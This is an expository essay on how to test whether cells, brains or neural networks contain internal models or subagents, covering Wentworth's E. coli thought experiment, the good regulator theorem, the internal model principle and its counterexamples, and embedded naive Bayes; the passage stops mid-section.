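# What Counts as Evidence for an Internal Model or a Subagent in Cells, Brains and Neural Networks

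## The question and where it came from

Researchers in biology, neuroscience and machine learning often explain a system's behaviour by saying that it has an internal model of its surroundings. An internal model, or world model, is a set of states inside the system that stand for states outside it. For example, they say that a rat's brain has a map of the maze, or that a bacterium has an estimate of where the sugar is. They also call such systems agents, meaning that goals and information about the surroundings help explain their behaviour. Some suspect that large systems, such as trained neural networks, contain subagents, which are parts that are themselves agents. It is hard to say which measurement would show any of these claims to be false.

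John Wentworth posed the problem as a thought experiment in *Embedded Agency: Not Just an AI Problem* (2019). He imagined that biologists had a complete physical model of *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, including the function of every gene, the kinetics of every reaction and the physics of the membrane and motors, and that their simulation correctly predicted every experiment. Biologists already say that the bacterium takes in information, processes it and makes decisions that roughly maximise its fitness. If they are right, the complete physics should be enough to recover the bacterium's model of the world and what it wants. Wentworth did not know which equations one would solve to recover them. A professor of computational biology he used to work with answered, "Isn't that, like, the entire problem of biology?"

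John Wentworth works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. In a 2022 interview for the podcast AXRP, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he described how a cell near a sugar cube swims towards the sugar. The cell is so small that any single measurement of the sugar gradient is extremely noisy, so it follows the concentration over time. While the concentration rises, the cell keeps swimming. When the concentration falls, the cell stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Biologists describe the underlying chemistry with equations for how concentrations change. No term in those equations is labelled "belief" or "goal". Biologists add those words by intuition, and Wentworth wants to replace that intuition with a calculation.

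He asks the same question about other systems. Economists say that market prices contain the best public estimates of future events, so what model of the economy do all the prices together imply, and what do the traders want? Given a map of every connection in a human brain and the dynamics of every type of cell, how could someone work out the person's beliefs and desires? His last example is a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one produces artificial samples, such as images, and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Engineers already have a complete description of this system, since they can print out every number in it, but the description does not show what model of the world the system implies. This suggests that a definition is missing and that more data alone would not supply it.

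Wentworth took his title from *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the obstacles to a theory of agents that are part of the world they act on. Traditional theory treats an agent as separate from its environment. The survey's example is Alexei, who plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and can hold every possible game in his head. Emmy, another agent in the survey, lives inside her environment. She is smaller than it, is made of the same stuff, and has no well-defined channels for input and output. A bacterium is in Emmy's position. A chain of reactions runs from the sugar outside to the motor inside, with no marked point where observation stops and decision begins. The survey also discusses subagents. A process that searches a rich enough space of candidate solutions may settle on one that itself searches for solutions, with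 a different goal.

### The basic concepts

In the standard theory, an agent's goal is a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Outcomes are uncertain, so the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The probabilities come from the agent's model of the world.

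Much of that model concerns hidden states, meaning facts that the agent cannot observe directly. For the bacterium, one hidden state is whether it is swimming up the sugar gradient or down it. It has only noisy readings to go on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its sensors register a rise in sugar 60% of the time when it is swimming up and 40% of the time when it is swimming down. Suppose also that the two directions are equally likely at the start. That starting probability of 0.5 is the prior. After one rise, Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the probability that takes the observation into account:

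P(up | rise) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6

This posterior serves as the prior for the next reading, and a second rise lifts it to about 0.69.

Hidden states also change. If there is a 10% chance that collisions with water molecules have reversed the cell's direction between readings, the probability falls from 0.6 to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58 before the second reading. A second rise then brings it to about 0.67. A filter is a procedure that keeps a running estimate in this way, first allowing for change and then taking in the new observation.

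A policy is the rule that maps a system's observations, and any goal it was given, to its actions. If a stretch of swimming up is worth 1, swimming down −1 and tumbling 0, then swimming has an expected utility of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 when the probability of "up" is 0.6. A cell that looks one step ahead should therefore keep swimming whenever "up" is more likely than "down".

A cell could follow this policy without containing anything that looks like a probability. Without the random reversals, each rise multiplies the odds of "up" by 1.5 and each fall divides them by 1.5, so the number of rises minus the number of falls determines the posterior exactly. A molecule that gained one unit with every rise and lost one with every fall would store everything the calculation needs. A definition of "internal model" has to settle whether that molecule is a belief about the gradient or just a counter.

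In an artificial neural network, the quantities to examine are the activations, which are the numbers that the network's units produce for a particular input. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights that were set in training, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The activations change from one input to the next, much as firing rates in a brain or concentrations in a cell change from moment to moment.

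### Why study a bacterium at all

Wentworth's research strategy is to choose a real system that seems to be an agent, apply the best available theory of agency to it, and try to work out its model and its goals. Where the theory fails, he repairs it to cover the system, then repeats the process. His first attempt failed because even an ideal financial market, from which nobody can extract free money, need not have a utility function.

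He has several reasons for working like this. Applying mathematics to a real system keeps it from drifting. The result is also informative either way, because a theory that fits reveals something about the system and a failure exposes a hole in the theory. In the AXRP interview he grants that the theory aims to describe the ideal agent, a limiting case. A human comes closer to it than *E. coli* does, and both come much closer than a rock. But researchers need hints from real agents to find the right concepts, because they don't find them by searching through theorems at random. His last reason is that much of alignment consists of working out what humans want and how they divide the world into concepts. If nobody can do that for a bacterium, researchers are unlikely to manage it for a person.

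*Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency* places this work in the descriptive branch of the field, not the normative branch, which asks how to build an ideal agent in principle. Some in the field see little need to study biology. The essay *Agent foundations* defends using almost exclusively mathematical methods because, it says, agency does not depend on what an agent is made of, though it concedes that researchers do not yet know which mathematical objects are the right ones.

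Wentworth accepts the objection that a theory drawn only from the real systems available to study will probably be incomplete, because they mostly lack reflection (reasoning about oneself) and planned self-modification, and an advanced AI might have both. He replies that physicists needed Newton's theory of gravity before they could find general relativity, which had to reproduce Newton's theory for slow objects and weak fields. This is a reasonable bet, but it assumes that agents with reflection obey an extension of the simpler theory and not a different one, which the analogy cannot establish.

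A second difficulty seems more serious. When a theory of agency fails to fit a system, one can repair the theory or conclude that the system was never an agent, and the strategy offers no rule for choosing. Wentworth repairs the theory in the case of markets because markets still resist exploitation, which is an independent reason for taking them seriously. Researchers also need independent reasons in the case of a bacterium or a neural network, and those have to come from tests.

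### Tracking, use and decouplability

Much confusion comes from treating separate tests as the same. An internal variable tracks an external one if the two vary together, which is easy to test by recording both and looking for a statistical dependence. According to *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion*, correlation of this kind is the basis for nearly all talk of representation in neuroscience.

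Correlation is a weak basis for calling a state a model. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the counterexamples of heart rate, which tracks excitement, and green leaves, which carry information about past sunlight. Correlation also runs in both directions, so a cause would represent its effects as much as they represent it. It leaves no room for error either, and calling a state a model adds very little if the state cannot be wrong about anything. For example, someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the image will reach left for an object on the right. It seems natural to say that the visual system has misrepresented the object's position, yet its internal states carry just as much information about the scene as before.

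Information can also be in a form that is hard to use. The retina's output contains enough information to identify an object, but extracting the identity takes much more processing. Researchers therefore often fit a probe, a simple and usually linear function that reads a chosen variable from neural activity or from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the rest of the system could easily use the information, but not that it does. Baker and colleagues stress that a state may carry relevant information in a convenient format and still have no effect on anything.

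Whether a system uses an internal variable is a causal question, so the direct test is to change the variable and see what changes downstream. Intervening on a visual area called MT alters monkeys' judgements of the overall direction of a field of moving dots, which is good evidence that the monkeys use the activity there. But finding some effect is not enough, since damage to almost any part of a system will change what it does. Biologists have known for decades that neurons in the frog's optic tectum, a visual centre in the midbrain, respond to moving dark spots and help produce the strike at prey, yet they still dispute what exactly the neurons represent. The effect has to match the variable's supposed content. If a variable stands for leftward motion, increasing it should make the animal behave as though there were more leftward motion.

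*Representation in large language models* (2025) describes a similar standard that the philosopher Harding proposed for language models in 2023. Harding requires that the activations carry information about a property, that the system use this information to perform a task, and that the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. The 2025 paper objects to including the task in the definition, because the same representation can lead to reliable success in one algorithm and reliable failure in another, and a mostly inaccurate representation may work perfectly well for a narrow task. This objection is sound for task performance. A test of whether a system uses a representation should check whether behaviour shifts in the direction that the content predicts, even if the shift leads to error.

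A further requirement is decouplability, which means that the internal state can keep representing the outside for a while without input from it, or can anticipate that input. The philosopher John Haugeland tied representation to features of the world that are not reliably present to the system. *Cognitive Perspectives on Context-based Decisions and Explanations* (2021) illustrates the idea with a person who plans a route to a museum that is out of sight, and with a flower that follows the sun. The person needs something inside to stand in for the museum, but the flower needs no stand-in for the sun because sunlight falls on it the whole time it is turning.

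Gładziejewski (2015), in *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations*, adds the example of a key, which opens a door only because its shape fits the lock, though nobody thinks it represents the lock. He then uses an imaginary self-driving car to distinguish weak from strong decouplability. The car steers through an S-shaped track because a rudder runs along an S-shaped groove inside the car. The groove is weakly decouplable because neither it nor the steering wheel has any causal contact with the track, but it guides the steering only while the car as a whole is on the track. Decouplability would be strong if the car also had a miniature of itself and a set of miniature tracks, so that it could try out different grooves before setting off. The philosopher Rick Grush explains motor imagery in a similar way. On his account, the brain runs an internal emulator of the body off-line,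 driving it with copies of motor commands.

A filter falls in between. If the readings stop in the bacterial example with random reversals, the estimate gradually returns from 0.67 towards 0.5, reaching about 0.52 after ten steps. Decouplability therefore comes in degrees, and a useful experiment measures how long the internal state remains informative after the input stops. Failing the test does not by itself rule out representation. Gładziejewski proposes that decouplability, structural resemblance, guidance of action and detection of error are together sufficient for representation, but he does not hold that each is necessary.

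### Behaviour and mechanism

A system's behaviour can look perfectly purposeful even when use and decouplability both fail, so it matters whether a definition of agency is behavioural, looking only at what a system does, or mechanistic, looking at how it does it. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* uses a mechanistic definition and supposes that the agent maximises an explicit utility function. If a cell that computed posteriors and expected utilities behaved just like a cell that swam whenever its counter stood above zero, the two would be the same kind of thing under a behavioural definition but might differ completely under a mechanistic one.

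Wentworth and Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the theory of agents, discussed whether *E. coli* differs in kind from a human in this respect. Garrabrant observed that the bacterium's actions can be modelled well as the output of a process that searches for good actions, although nothing inside the bacterium works that way. He thought the mechanism mattered more than the behaviour, but that the field was much closer to having behavioural definitions than mechanistic ones. Wentworth thought the difference was that a human's model of the world contains an explicit model of the human, while the bacterium's contains no such model of itself. He said the remaining task is to derive the likely mechanism from what evolution selected for. On that view, the behavioural and mechanistic definitions should eventually converge, but nobody has yet produced the derivation.

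Other participants in these discussions raised a well-known weakness of behavioural definitions, which is that one can fit a utility function to any sequence of actions. One commenter argued that vapour bubbles in a pot of boiling water "maximise their volume" in much the same sense as bacteria seek sugar. Some conclude that talk of goals is only a convenient way of predicting complicated things, a position close to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance. Wentworth's answer, in the comments on *Embedded Agency: Not Just an AI Problem*, is to look inside the system. Suppose someone proposes that an agent likes to travel in circles. An observer who sees only the path cannot rule this out, but someone who knows the internal workings can look for an internal notion of travelling in circles and check what the system computes with it. This would exclude the bubbles, but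 it requires a way to recognise such a notion among thousands of chemical concentrations or millions of activations, which is the problem the thought experiment posed.

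## Control theorems and why their definition of a model is too weak

Control theory is the mathematics of keeping a machine or process in a desired state. Two of its results are mostly sound mathematically, but they rely on a definition of "model" that even a rock can satisfy. Psychologists, neuroscientists and roboticists often cite these results as proof that anything that controls its surroundings well must contain a model of them. If they are right, a bacterium's success at finding sugar would be enough to show that it has a model, even if nobody could locate the model among thousands of chemical concentrations.

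### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, describe regulation with three variables. S is the state of the system under control, R is what the regulator does, and Z is the outcome, which S and R determine together. In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. S covers the movements of the bird and the gun, R covers events in the hunter's brain, and Z is a hit or a miss.

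One would expect a good regulator to be one that produces good outcomes. Conant and Ashby mention that definition but adopt another, on which regulation succeeds when the entropy of Z is as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

The entropy of the outcomes is 0 when the same outcome always occurs, and 1 bit when two outcomes are equally likely. If lower entropy is the only standard for better regulation, a hunter who always misses regulates as well as one who always hits.

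Their theorem is that the simplest regulator with minimal H(Z) chooses R as a function of S. To prove it, suppose that in some state s the regulator sometimes does r₁, which leads to z₁, and sometimes r₂, which leads to a different outcome, z₂. Shifting a little probability from one act to the other, in whichever direction makes the probabilities of z₁ and z₂ more unequal, would lower the entropy. For example, if these are the only two outcomes, a shift from 50/50 to 60/40 lowers it from 1 bit to 0.97. So if the entropy is already minimal, all the acts the regulator uses in a given state must lead to the same outcome. The simplest such regulator uses only one act in each state, which makes R a function of S.

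Conant and Ashby count any such function as a model, and they conclude that the brain must learn by forming models of its environment. They admit that other regulators may do equally well without being models, but dismiss these as "unnecessarily complex", so they have not proved the "every" in their title. A worse problem is that any function counts. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, imagines a golfer on a green that slopes so that the ball always rolls into the hole. S is the location of the hole, R is the angle of the putter, and Z is whether the ball goes in. A putter that stays at 63 degrees is a perfect regulator, and no regulator could be simpler. Its angle is also a function of the hole's location, because a constant is a function of anything, so a "model" in this sense does not have to track what it models.

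In *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) adds that the proof gives the regulator direct access to S. A regulator that merely copied S into R would count as a model without inferring anything. A real regulator has to estimate the system's state from incomplete evidence, and the theorem omits this step.

### The internal model principle

In 1976 the control theorists Francis and Wonham published a more exact result for linear systems, whose equations only add variables and multiply them by constants. They considered controllers that cancel a class of disturbances completely, even when the system's parameters change slightly. Such a controller must use feedback and contain a copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbances. The usual example is an integrator, a component that adds up the error over time. When the error is zero, the integrator's next value equals its present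 one. A constant disturbance follows the same rule, which is why an integrator can cancel it exactly. Biologists have also found integral feedback in bacteria.

Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, gives a general version that needs only sets of states and functions between them. It divides the world into an exosystem, which generates the signals or disturbances, a plant, which is the thing under control, and a controller. For a ship on autopilot, these could be the waves, the ship and the autopilot. The theorem has four assumptions:

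- **Internal stability.** The whole system eventually settles into a regime in which the state of the exosystem determines the states of the controller and the plant.
- **Perfect regulation.** In the long run the system stays within a set of good states, usually those with zero error.
- **Error feedback.** Only an error signal drives the controller, so while the error is zero, its next state depends on its current state alone.
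- **Exosystem detectability.** During perfect regulation, the full sequence of controller states would reveal which state the exosystem started in.

The controller then contains an "internal model" in the sense that it meets two criteria. First, the controller is autonomous, meaning that its states follow one another by a fixed rule that depends only on those states. Second, there is an injective map from exosystem states to controller states, so different exosystem states always correspond to different controller states.

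*The Internal Model Principle* (Harwood, 2025) gives a short proof that the map is injective. Suppose two different exosystem states corresponded to the same controller state. Since the controller is autonomous, it would go through the same sequence of states in both cases. One could not tell from that sequence which state the exosystem had started in, which contradicts detectability.

This is a better definition than Conant and Ashby's. It excludes the putter, because a constant cannot be an injective function of a moving hole's position, and it requires the controller to follow both the current state and the dynamics of the outside world. But much of the conclusion is already in the assumptions, since controller autonomy restates error feedback. When a reader complained that the theorem seemed to assume what it proved, Harwood largely agreed, but replied that the interesting claim is that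 working controllers naturally satisfy the assumptions.

Many controllers are never autonomous. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) give the example of a controller that has to keep a noisy system within some margin of a target, and so must keep reacting to the noise. Wonham himself regards the principle as a crude picture of a primitive intelligence, which leaves learning and real problem-solving for later work.

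### A bicycle spring and a rock

Thobani's first counterexample to the principle is a bicycle with a suspension spring. The exosystem is the ground under the front wheel, and its state is (H, ΔH), the height of the ground and the change in height by the next moment. The plant is the frame, which is in a good state when it is level. Thobani stipulates that this happens exactly when ΔH = 0. The controller is the spring, with state (L, ΔL), its length and the change in its length. The ground follows a simple rule:

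H(t+1) = H(t) + ΔH(t)

ΔH(t+1) = ΔH(t)/2 if |ΔH(t)| ≥ 0.1, and 0 otherwise

If the height starts at 0 and the first change is 0.4, the heights are 0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.75, and then stay at 0.75. Higher ground compresses the spring more, so each height corresponds to exactly one spring length. If the spring is 10 units long at height 0 and shortens by one unit for each unit of height, its lengths are 10, 9.6, 9.4, 9.3, 9.25, and then stay at 9.25.

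All four assumptions hold. The ground determines the states of the spring and the frame, the frame eventually becomes level and stays level, the force on the spring then stops changing, and the sequence of lengths is enough to determine the starting height. The map from ground to spring is injective, and because the ground follows a fixed rule, the spring's states do too. By Wonham's criteria, the spring has an internal model of the ground.

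Thobani gives two reasons for rejecting this. First, the spring doesn't use the correspondence, which exists only because the ground pushes on the spring. Second, no one could run the spring offline to predict the terrain ahead. If a rider lifts the wheel, the spring relaxes to the same length whatever the terrain, so it fails the decouplability test.

The theorem has no condition that excludes this spring, though a control engineer might object that the spring doesn't regulate anything, since the frame becomes level only when the ground does. In *Seven Ways to Improve the Internal Model Principle* (2025), Harwood likewise complains that the theorem's assumptions never require the controller to act on anything.

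A defender of the principle could require causal decoupling, meaning that the exosystem must not affect the controller while regulation is perfect. This would rule out the bicycle, because the ground sets the spring's length at every moment. Thobani replies that people who cite the principle rarely check for decoupling, and that the requirement would not save the principle anyway.

His second counterexample needs an object with two features. One is a clock, meaning a part that is in a different state at every moment. The other is a record, a part that the exosystem sets once at the start and never changes afterwards. Imagine a rock on a beach where a wave arrives every hour, alternately high and low. The rock's radioactive decay serves as the clock. If the first wave is high, it throws the rock far up the beach. If it is low, it drags the rock down to the seabed. No later wave moves it. The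 rock's position and the number of hours since the first wave then determine the current wave:

| Position of the rock | Wave at even hours | Wave at odd hours |
|---|---|---|
| Beach | High | Low |
| Seabed | Low | High |

We can sort the rock's states into two groups. Group A contains "beach, even hour" and "seabed, odd hour", and group B contains the other two combinations. The rock is in group A whenever the wave is high and in group B whenever it is low, and it alternates between them by itself, so both criteria hold. Causal decoupling also holds, because nothing in the sea affects the rock after the first wave. The same construction works for any exosystem with a fixed rule, because its starting state and the elapsed time determine its current state.

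Thobani considers whether a person could at least use the rock to predict the waves. He argues that this would require a way to recognise the groups without looking at the sea, and that a list of their members would be infinitely long because the clock never repeats. His argument seems wrong for his own example, where anyone can check the rock's position and whether the hour is even. It is stronger when the exosystem is complicated, because the user would have to apply the exosystem's rule step by step to get from a starting state and a time to the current state. The user would then be doing the modelling, and the rock would supply only the starting state and the time.

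In his view, the criteria fail to require predictions that something can use. In a genuine model, variables serve as predictions about the target system, and an agent, such as a controller or a person, can use them to succeed at a task. He thinks some degree of decouplability may also be necessary, but he considers use the central issue. The rock doesn't use predictions in this way. Moving it from the beach to the seabed reverses what it supposedly indicates about the waves, but doesn't change what the rock does.

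I think this diagnosis is right, but Thobani's definition of a model already refers to an agent, so using it to identify agents by their models would be circular. To avoid this, an experimenter has to establish that the system uses the model by showing which interventions change which behaviour, without first deciding whether the system is an agent.

Harwood makes a different objection using two accurate clocks, one in Aberystwyth and one in Brighton. Their states correspond perfectly, so each "models" the other. But if someone moves the hands of the Brighton clock, the Aberystwyth clock does not change, whereas a model ought to change when the world does. An autonomous controller cannot change in this way, so its match with the world will fail as soon as the world contains any randomness. A filter avoids this problem because its state evolves on its own between observations and is corrected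 by each new one. The rock's state also evolves on its own but is never corrected, while the spring only responds to the ground from moment to moment.

### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth adds a delay between the evidence and the decision. The regulator first receives evidence X about the state S and keeps only a summary, M. Later it receives a second input, Y, which determines its task, and it chooses an action using only M and Y. He assumes that the regulator chooses optimally and stores as little information as possible. He also assumes that the tasks vary enough that, whenever two pieces of evidence lead to different posteriors, the best action differs in at least one task.

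Under these conditions M corresponds one-to-one with the posterior for S. If two pieces of evidence give the same posterior, the same actions are best in every task, so a summary that distinguished between them would store something unnecessary. If they give different posteriors, some task requires different actions, so the summaries have to differ. (To keep the proof simple, Wentworth assumes that there is only one optimal strategy.)

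Without random reversals, the bacterium with a molecular counter had a posterior for "up" of 0.6 after one rise in sugar and about 0.69 after two. Suppose that the cell later gets the chance to buy a bet that pays 1 if it is heading up, at a price it learns only then. At a price of 0.65, it should refuse after one rise and accept after two. For any two different posteriors, there is a price at which the cell should accept with one and refuse with the other, so an optimal cell must store the posterior or something equivalent, such as the counter. The theorem determines what information the cell stores but not its format, so in this setting there is no need to choose between calling the molecule a belief and calling it a counter.

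This definition gives sensible results for all the counterexamples. The golfer has only one task, in which every action is equally good, so the minimal summary is empty. The spring has no delay and nothing to store. The rock stores the time and height of the first wave, but no later choice depends on them, so it stores more than it needs.

These conditions are very demanding. No real cell or network is exactly optimal or stores exactly the minimum, although later theorems about goal-directed policies relax the optimality requirement. A real bacterium also faces only a small part of the full range of bets. If it only ever chooses between swimming and tumbling, it needs only enough information to make that choice. The conditions are sufficient for a model but not necessary, so a cell that fails them may still have one.

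### Beliefs that an observer assigns

Baltieri and colleagues accept the internal model principle and interpret its models in Bayesian terms. On their definition, one system models another if it behaves like a simplified version of it. Each state of the modelled system maps to a state of the model, every state of the model has at least one state mapped to it, and updating before mapping gives the same result as mapping before updating. They show that error feedback and perfect regulation make the controller a model of the entire system, including the plant and the controller itself. To get a model of the environment alone, one must also assume that each state of the environment corresponds to exactly one state of the whole system, which they find hard to motivate.

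They then read the map backwards, so that each controller state corresponds to a set of outside states. An observer can treat this set as a belief that the world is in one of them. Baltieri and colleagues prove that these beliefs change as a Bayesian filter requires, if the filter works with possibilities instead of probabilities. This filter is very limited, because observations never affect its beliefs and the beliefs for different controller states never overlap. The principle's definition of a model therefore covers how beliefs should change as the world changes but omits how they should change in response to observations, which helps to explain how the rock could pass.

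*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement of autonomy. The agent acts according to its internal state, receives a sensor reading and updates that state. An observer chooses which combinations of agent state and environment state are acceptable, and these form the good set. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty regulating set, which is a set of combinations that the system never leaves once inside. The belief associated with an agent state is the set of environment states paired with it in the regulating set.

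For example, suppose a thermostat switches the heating on at 20°C or below and off at 24°C or above. The room warms by one degree a minute when the heating is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off, and the good set runs from 19°C to 25°C. In whole degrees, "on" with 19 to 23 and "off" with 21 to 25 together form a regulating set. An observer can therefore say that the thermostat "believes" the room is between 19°C and 23°C when the heating is on, and between 21°C and 25°C when it is off. If the heating is on and the sensor registers 24°C, the thermostat switches the heating off, and its new "belief" includes the true temperature.

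Virgo and colleagues prove that any good regulator can be assigned beliefs that update consistently with its actions and sensor readings and always imply that its goal is met. They accept that some of these models are trivial. A doorstop, for example, has only one state, so its "belief" never changes, unlike a detective's beliefs, which change with every clue. The putter's model is trivial, like the doorstop's.

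The rock, however, does not. If the observer counts every state as good, the four combinations in the table above form a regulating set, and the rock acquires a belief about the waves that changes every hour and is always correct. The spring also acquires a correct belief about the height of the ground. This would probably not trouble Virgo and colleagues, because they treat a model as part of a stance that an observer takes towards a system. Other ways of mapping physical states to beliefs raise the same issue. But if every successful regulator has a model by definition, no experiment on a successful regulator could show that it lacks one. An experiment might measure how closely the regulator and its environment depend on each other. Virgo and colleagues call this intertwinedness and suggest that it separates the detective from the doorstop, but they do not yet define it.

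*The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) instead compares the outcome with what would have happened without the regulator. Ruffini measures the complexity of a record of outcomes by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and a good regulator makes the record simpler. The more it simplifies the record, the less probable is any particular pairing of world and regulator in which the two share little information. The putter and the rock fail this test, since the ball goes in without the putter and the waves are the same without the rock. A suspension that smoothed the ride would pass. But Ruffini's "model" is only shared information, so a key that fits a lock would also contain a model of the lock. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program exactly, so any real test would have to rely on estimates from data compression.

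### Models in the dynamics of acting

All these definitions locate the model in the controller's states. Enactivists, who hold that cognition consists in an organism's active engagement with its surroundings, think this is the wrong place for it. Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston (2019) defend a version of this view in *A tale of two densities*, working within the free-energy principle, a theory on which organisms persist by avoiding surprising sensory states. They argue that in their theory the brain's generative model, a probabilistic account of how hidden causes produce sensations, is a control system for selecting actions, whereas many scientists who describe the brain in Bayesian terms treat it as an inner map. Thobani reads them as locating the model in the organism's whole dynamics, including what the organism does over time.

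Virgo and colleagues' theorem gives this idea some support. It covers organisms that regulate their own bodies as well as devices that regulate their surroundings, so an organism that keeps itself alive has a model of its environment in their sense. They compare this with the enactivist claim that things have meaning for an organism because it has to maintain itself.

Thobani answers that enactivists who do without representation need some other way to exclude trivial cases. Requiring action would exclude his rock, which does nothing, but it would not obviously exclude a working suspension, which pushes on the frame in response to every bump. He also points out that many scientists value internal models because they let an organism consider an action without performing it, which is hard to reconcile with a model that exists only in the action itself. Moreover, if the model is the whole pattern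 of successful action, then "it has a model" means little more than "it regulates well", and the model cannot explain the success.

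## Solving for a model inside a computation

Rocks and springs can meet the control theorems' criteria for a model because a correspondence with the outside world is easy to arrange. A researcher can instead start from the calculation inside a system and check whether it amounts to probabilistic inference, as in Wentworth's proposed test, embedded naive Bayes. The test solves an equation for the model, and for some calculations the equation has no useful solution.

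### Embedded naive Bayes

Naive Bayes is a simple statistical model with one hidden state and several pieces of evidence. It assumes that, given the hidden state, the pieces of evidence are independent of one another. In Wentworth's example, the hidden state is whether an earthquake is happening, and the evidence comes from unreliable sensors, each of which either fires or stays silent. Because the sensors err independently, each one multiplies the odds of a quake by its own factor. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

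ln [P(quake | x) / P(no quake | x)] = ln [P(quake) / P(no quake)] + Σ ln [P(xᵢ | quake) / P(xᵢ | no quake)]

The left side is the log odds of a quake given all the readings x. On the right, the first term is the prior, and each term in the sum is the evidence from one sensor.

Suppose the prior probability of a quake is 1%. Sensor A fires in 80% of quakes and 10% of quiet periods, and sensor B fires in 60% of quakes and 30% of quiet periods. The prior log odds are ln(1/99), or −4.595. Sensor A adds ln 8 = 2.079 if it fires and subtracts 1.504 if it is silent. Sensor B adds ln 2 = 0.693 if it fires and subtracts 0.560 if it is silent. If both fire, the total is −1.823, or odds of 16 to 99, which is a probability of about 14%.

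| Sensors firing | Log odds of a quake | Probability of a quake |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −6.66 | 0.13% |
| B only | −5.41 | 0.45% |
| A only | −3.08 | 4.4% |
| Both | −1.82 | 14% |

A seismologist who knows no statistics might give each sensor one score for firing and another for silence, based on how reliable she thinks it is, and then add up the scores. Wentworth points out that she is using naive Bayes without knowing it. If her scores are poor, she is still using a model of the sensors, but the model is wrong.

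To generalise, let f(x) be whatever a system computes from its inputs. If the system embeds a naive Bayes model, there must be a function G that translates f(x) into the log odds of some hidden state. The formula above then becomes:

G(f(x)) = c + Σ gᵢ(xᵢ), for every possible x

Here c is the prior log odds and gᵢ is the evidence from input i. The researcher knows f from studying the system and has to solve for G, c and the gᵢ, but doesn't have to decide in advance what the hidden state is. A hidden state with more than two possible values needs one such equation for each value.

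For the seismologist, G can leave the total unchanged. A system that multiplies positive inputs also passes, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Wentworth's example of a system that fails is a tower of three powers, in which the exponent of one input is itself a power.

Exclusive-or is a simpler failure. It takes two binary inputs and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Writing u for G(0) and v for G(1), the four possible inputs give four equations:

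u = c + g₁(0) + g₂(0)

u = c + g₁(1) + g₂(1)

v = c + g₁(0) + g₂(1)

v = c + g₁(1) + g₂(0)

The right sides of the first two equations have the same sum as those of the last two, so 2u = 2v and u = v. Comparing the first equation with the third then gives g₂(0) = g₂(1), and comparing it with the fourth gives g₁(0) = g₁(1). Both functions are constant, so no reading is evidence for anything and the posterior always equals the prior. A device that sounds when exactly one sensor fires therefore does not combine the sensors' readings as independent evidence of a quake. It could still embed a model in which the sensors are not independent.

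### The missing condition

A commenter on the proposal noticed that constants solve the equation for any f. Wentworth agreed that some assumptions were missing, and said he had left them out because he was not yet sure which were right. The simplest option, which he found in a textbook by Aczél, is to require the functions to be monotonic, meaning that they never switch between increasing and decreasing. If G must also be strictly increasing, exclusive-or has no solution. But Wentworth thought that mathematicians usually make this assumption for convenience rather than on principle.

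Requiring G to be monotonic would not be enough anyway. Consider a device that stores 0 if neither sensor fires, 1 if only B does, 2 if only A does and 3 if both do. It records its inputs without inferring anything. Yet a strictly increasing G can translate these four numbers into the log odds in the table, so the device passes. It would also pass with any other model in which both sensors count in favour of a quake and A counts for more. Whenever a system gives a different output for every input, G can be a lookup table that does all the inference. The equation constrains a system only when different inputs give the same output, because the model must then assign those inputs the same posterior. Wentworth's repair of the good regulator theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the regulator stores as little as possible.

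The test can also be too strict. Suppose an alarm calculates the exact posterior and rings if it is above 10%, which according to the table happens only when both sensors fire. Algebra like that for exclusive-or shows that "ring only if both fire" has only the constant solution, so the alarm's output fails the test even though its calculation was exact. A researcher therefore has to apply the equation to quantities inside the system as well as to its final decisions. Wentworth suggests picking a chunk of a large computation and checking whether it embeds a model, without first deciding where the agent ends and its environment begins. This seems a good use of the idea, but a search through thousands of chunks would also find many that pass only because they preserve their inputs.

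### Mapping physical states to beliefs

Naive Bayes handles a single batch of evidence about a fixed hidden state. A bacterium gets its readings one after another, and the direction it is swimming in keeps changing. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, give a more general definition that covers this case. Their "machine" has an internal state y, receives a reading s and moves to a new state y′, possibly at random. An interpretation of the machine has two parts:

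- **An interpretation map, ψ.** For each internal state y, it gives a belief, which is a probability ψ(h | y) for every hidden state h.
- **A model, κ.** It gives the probability κ(h′, s | h) that hidden state h changes to h′ and produces the reading s.

The interpretation is consistent if the following equation holds whenever reading s can take the machine from y to y′:

ψ(h′ | y′) = Σₕ κ(h′, s | h) ψ(h | y) / Σₕ Σₕ″ κ(h″, s | h) ψ(h | y)

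The left side is the belief for the state the machine moves to. The right side is the posterior that Bayes' rule gives when you start with the belief for y and then see s. So the machine's physics has to take it to a state whose belief is that posterior.

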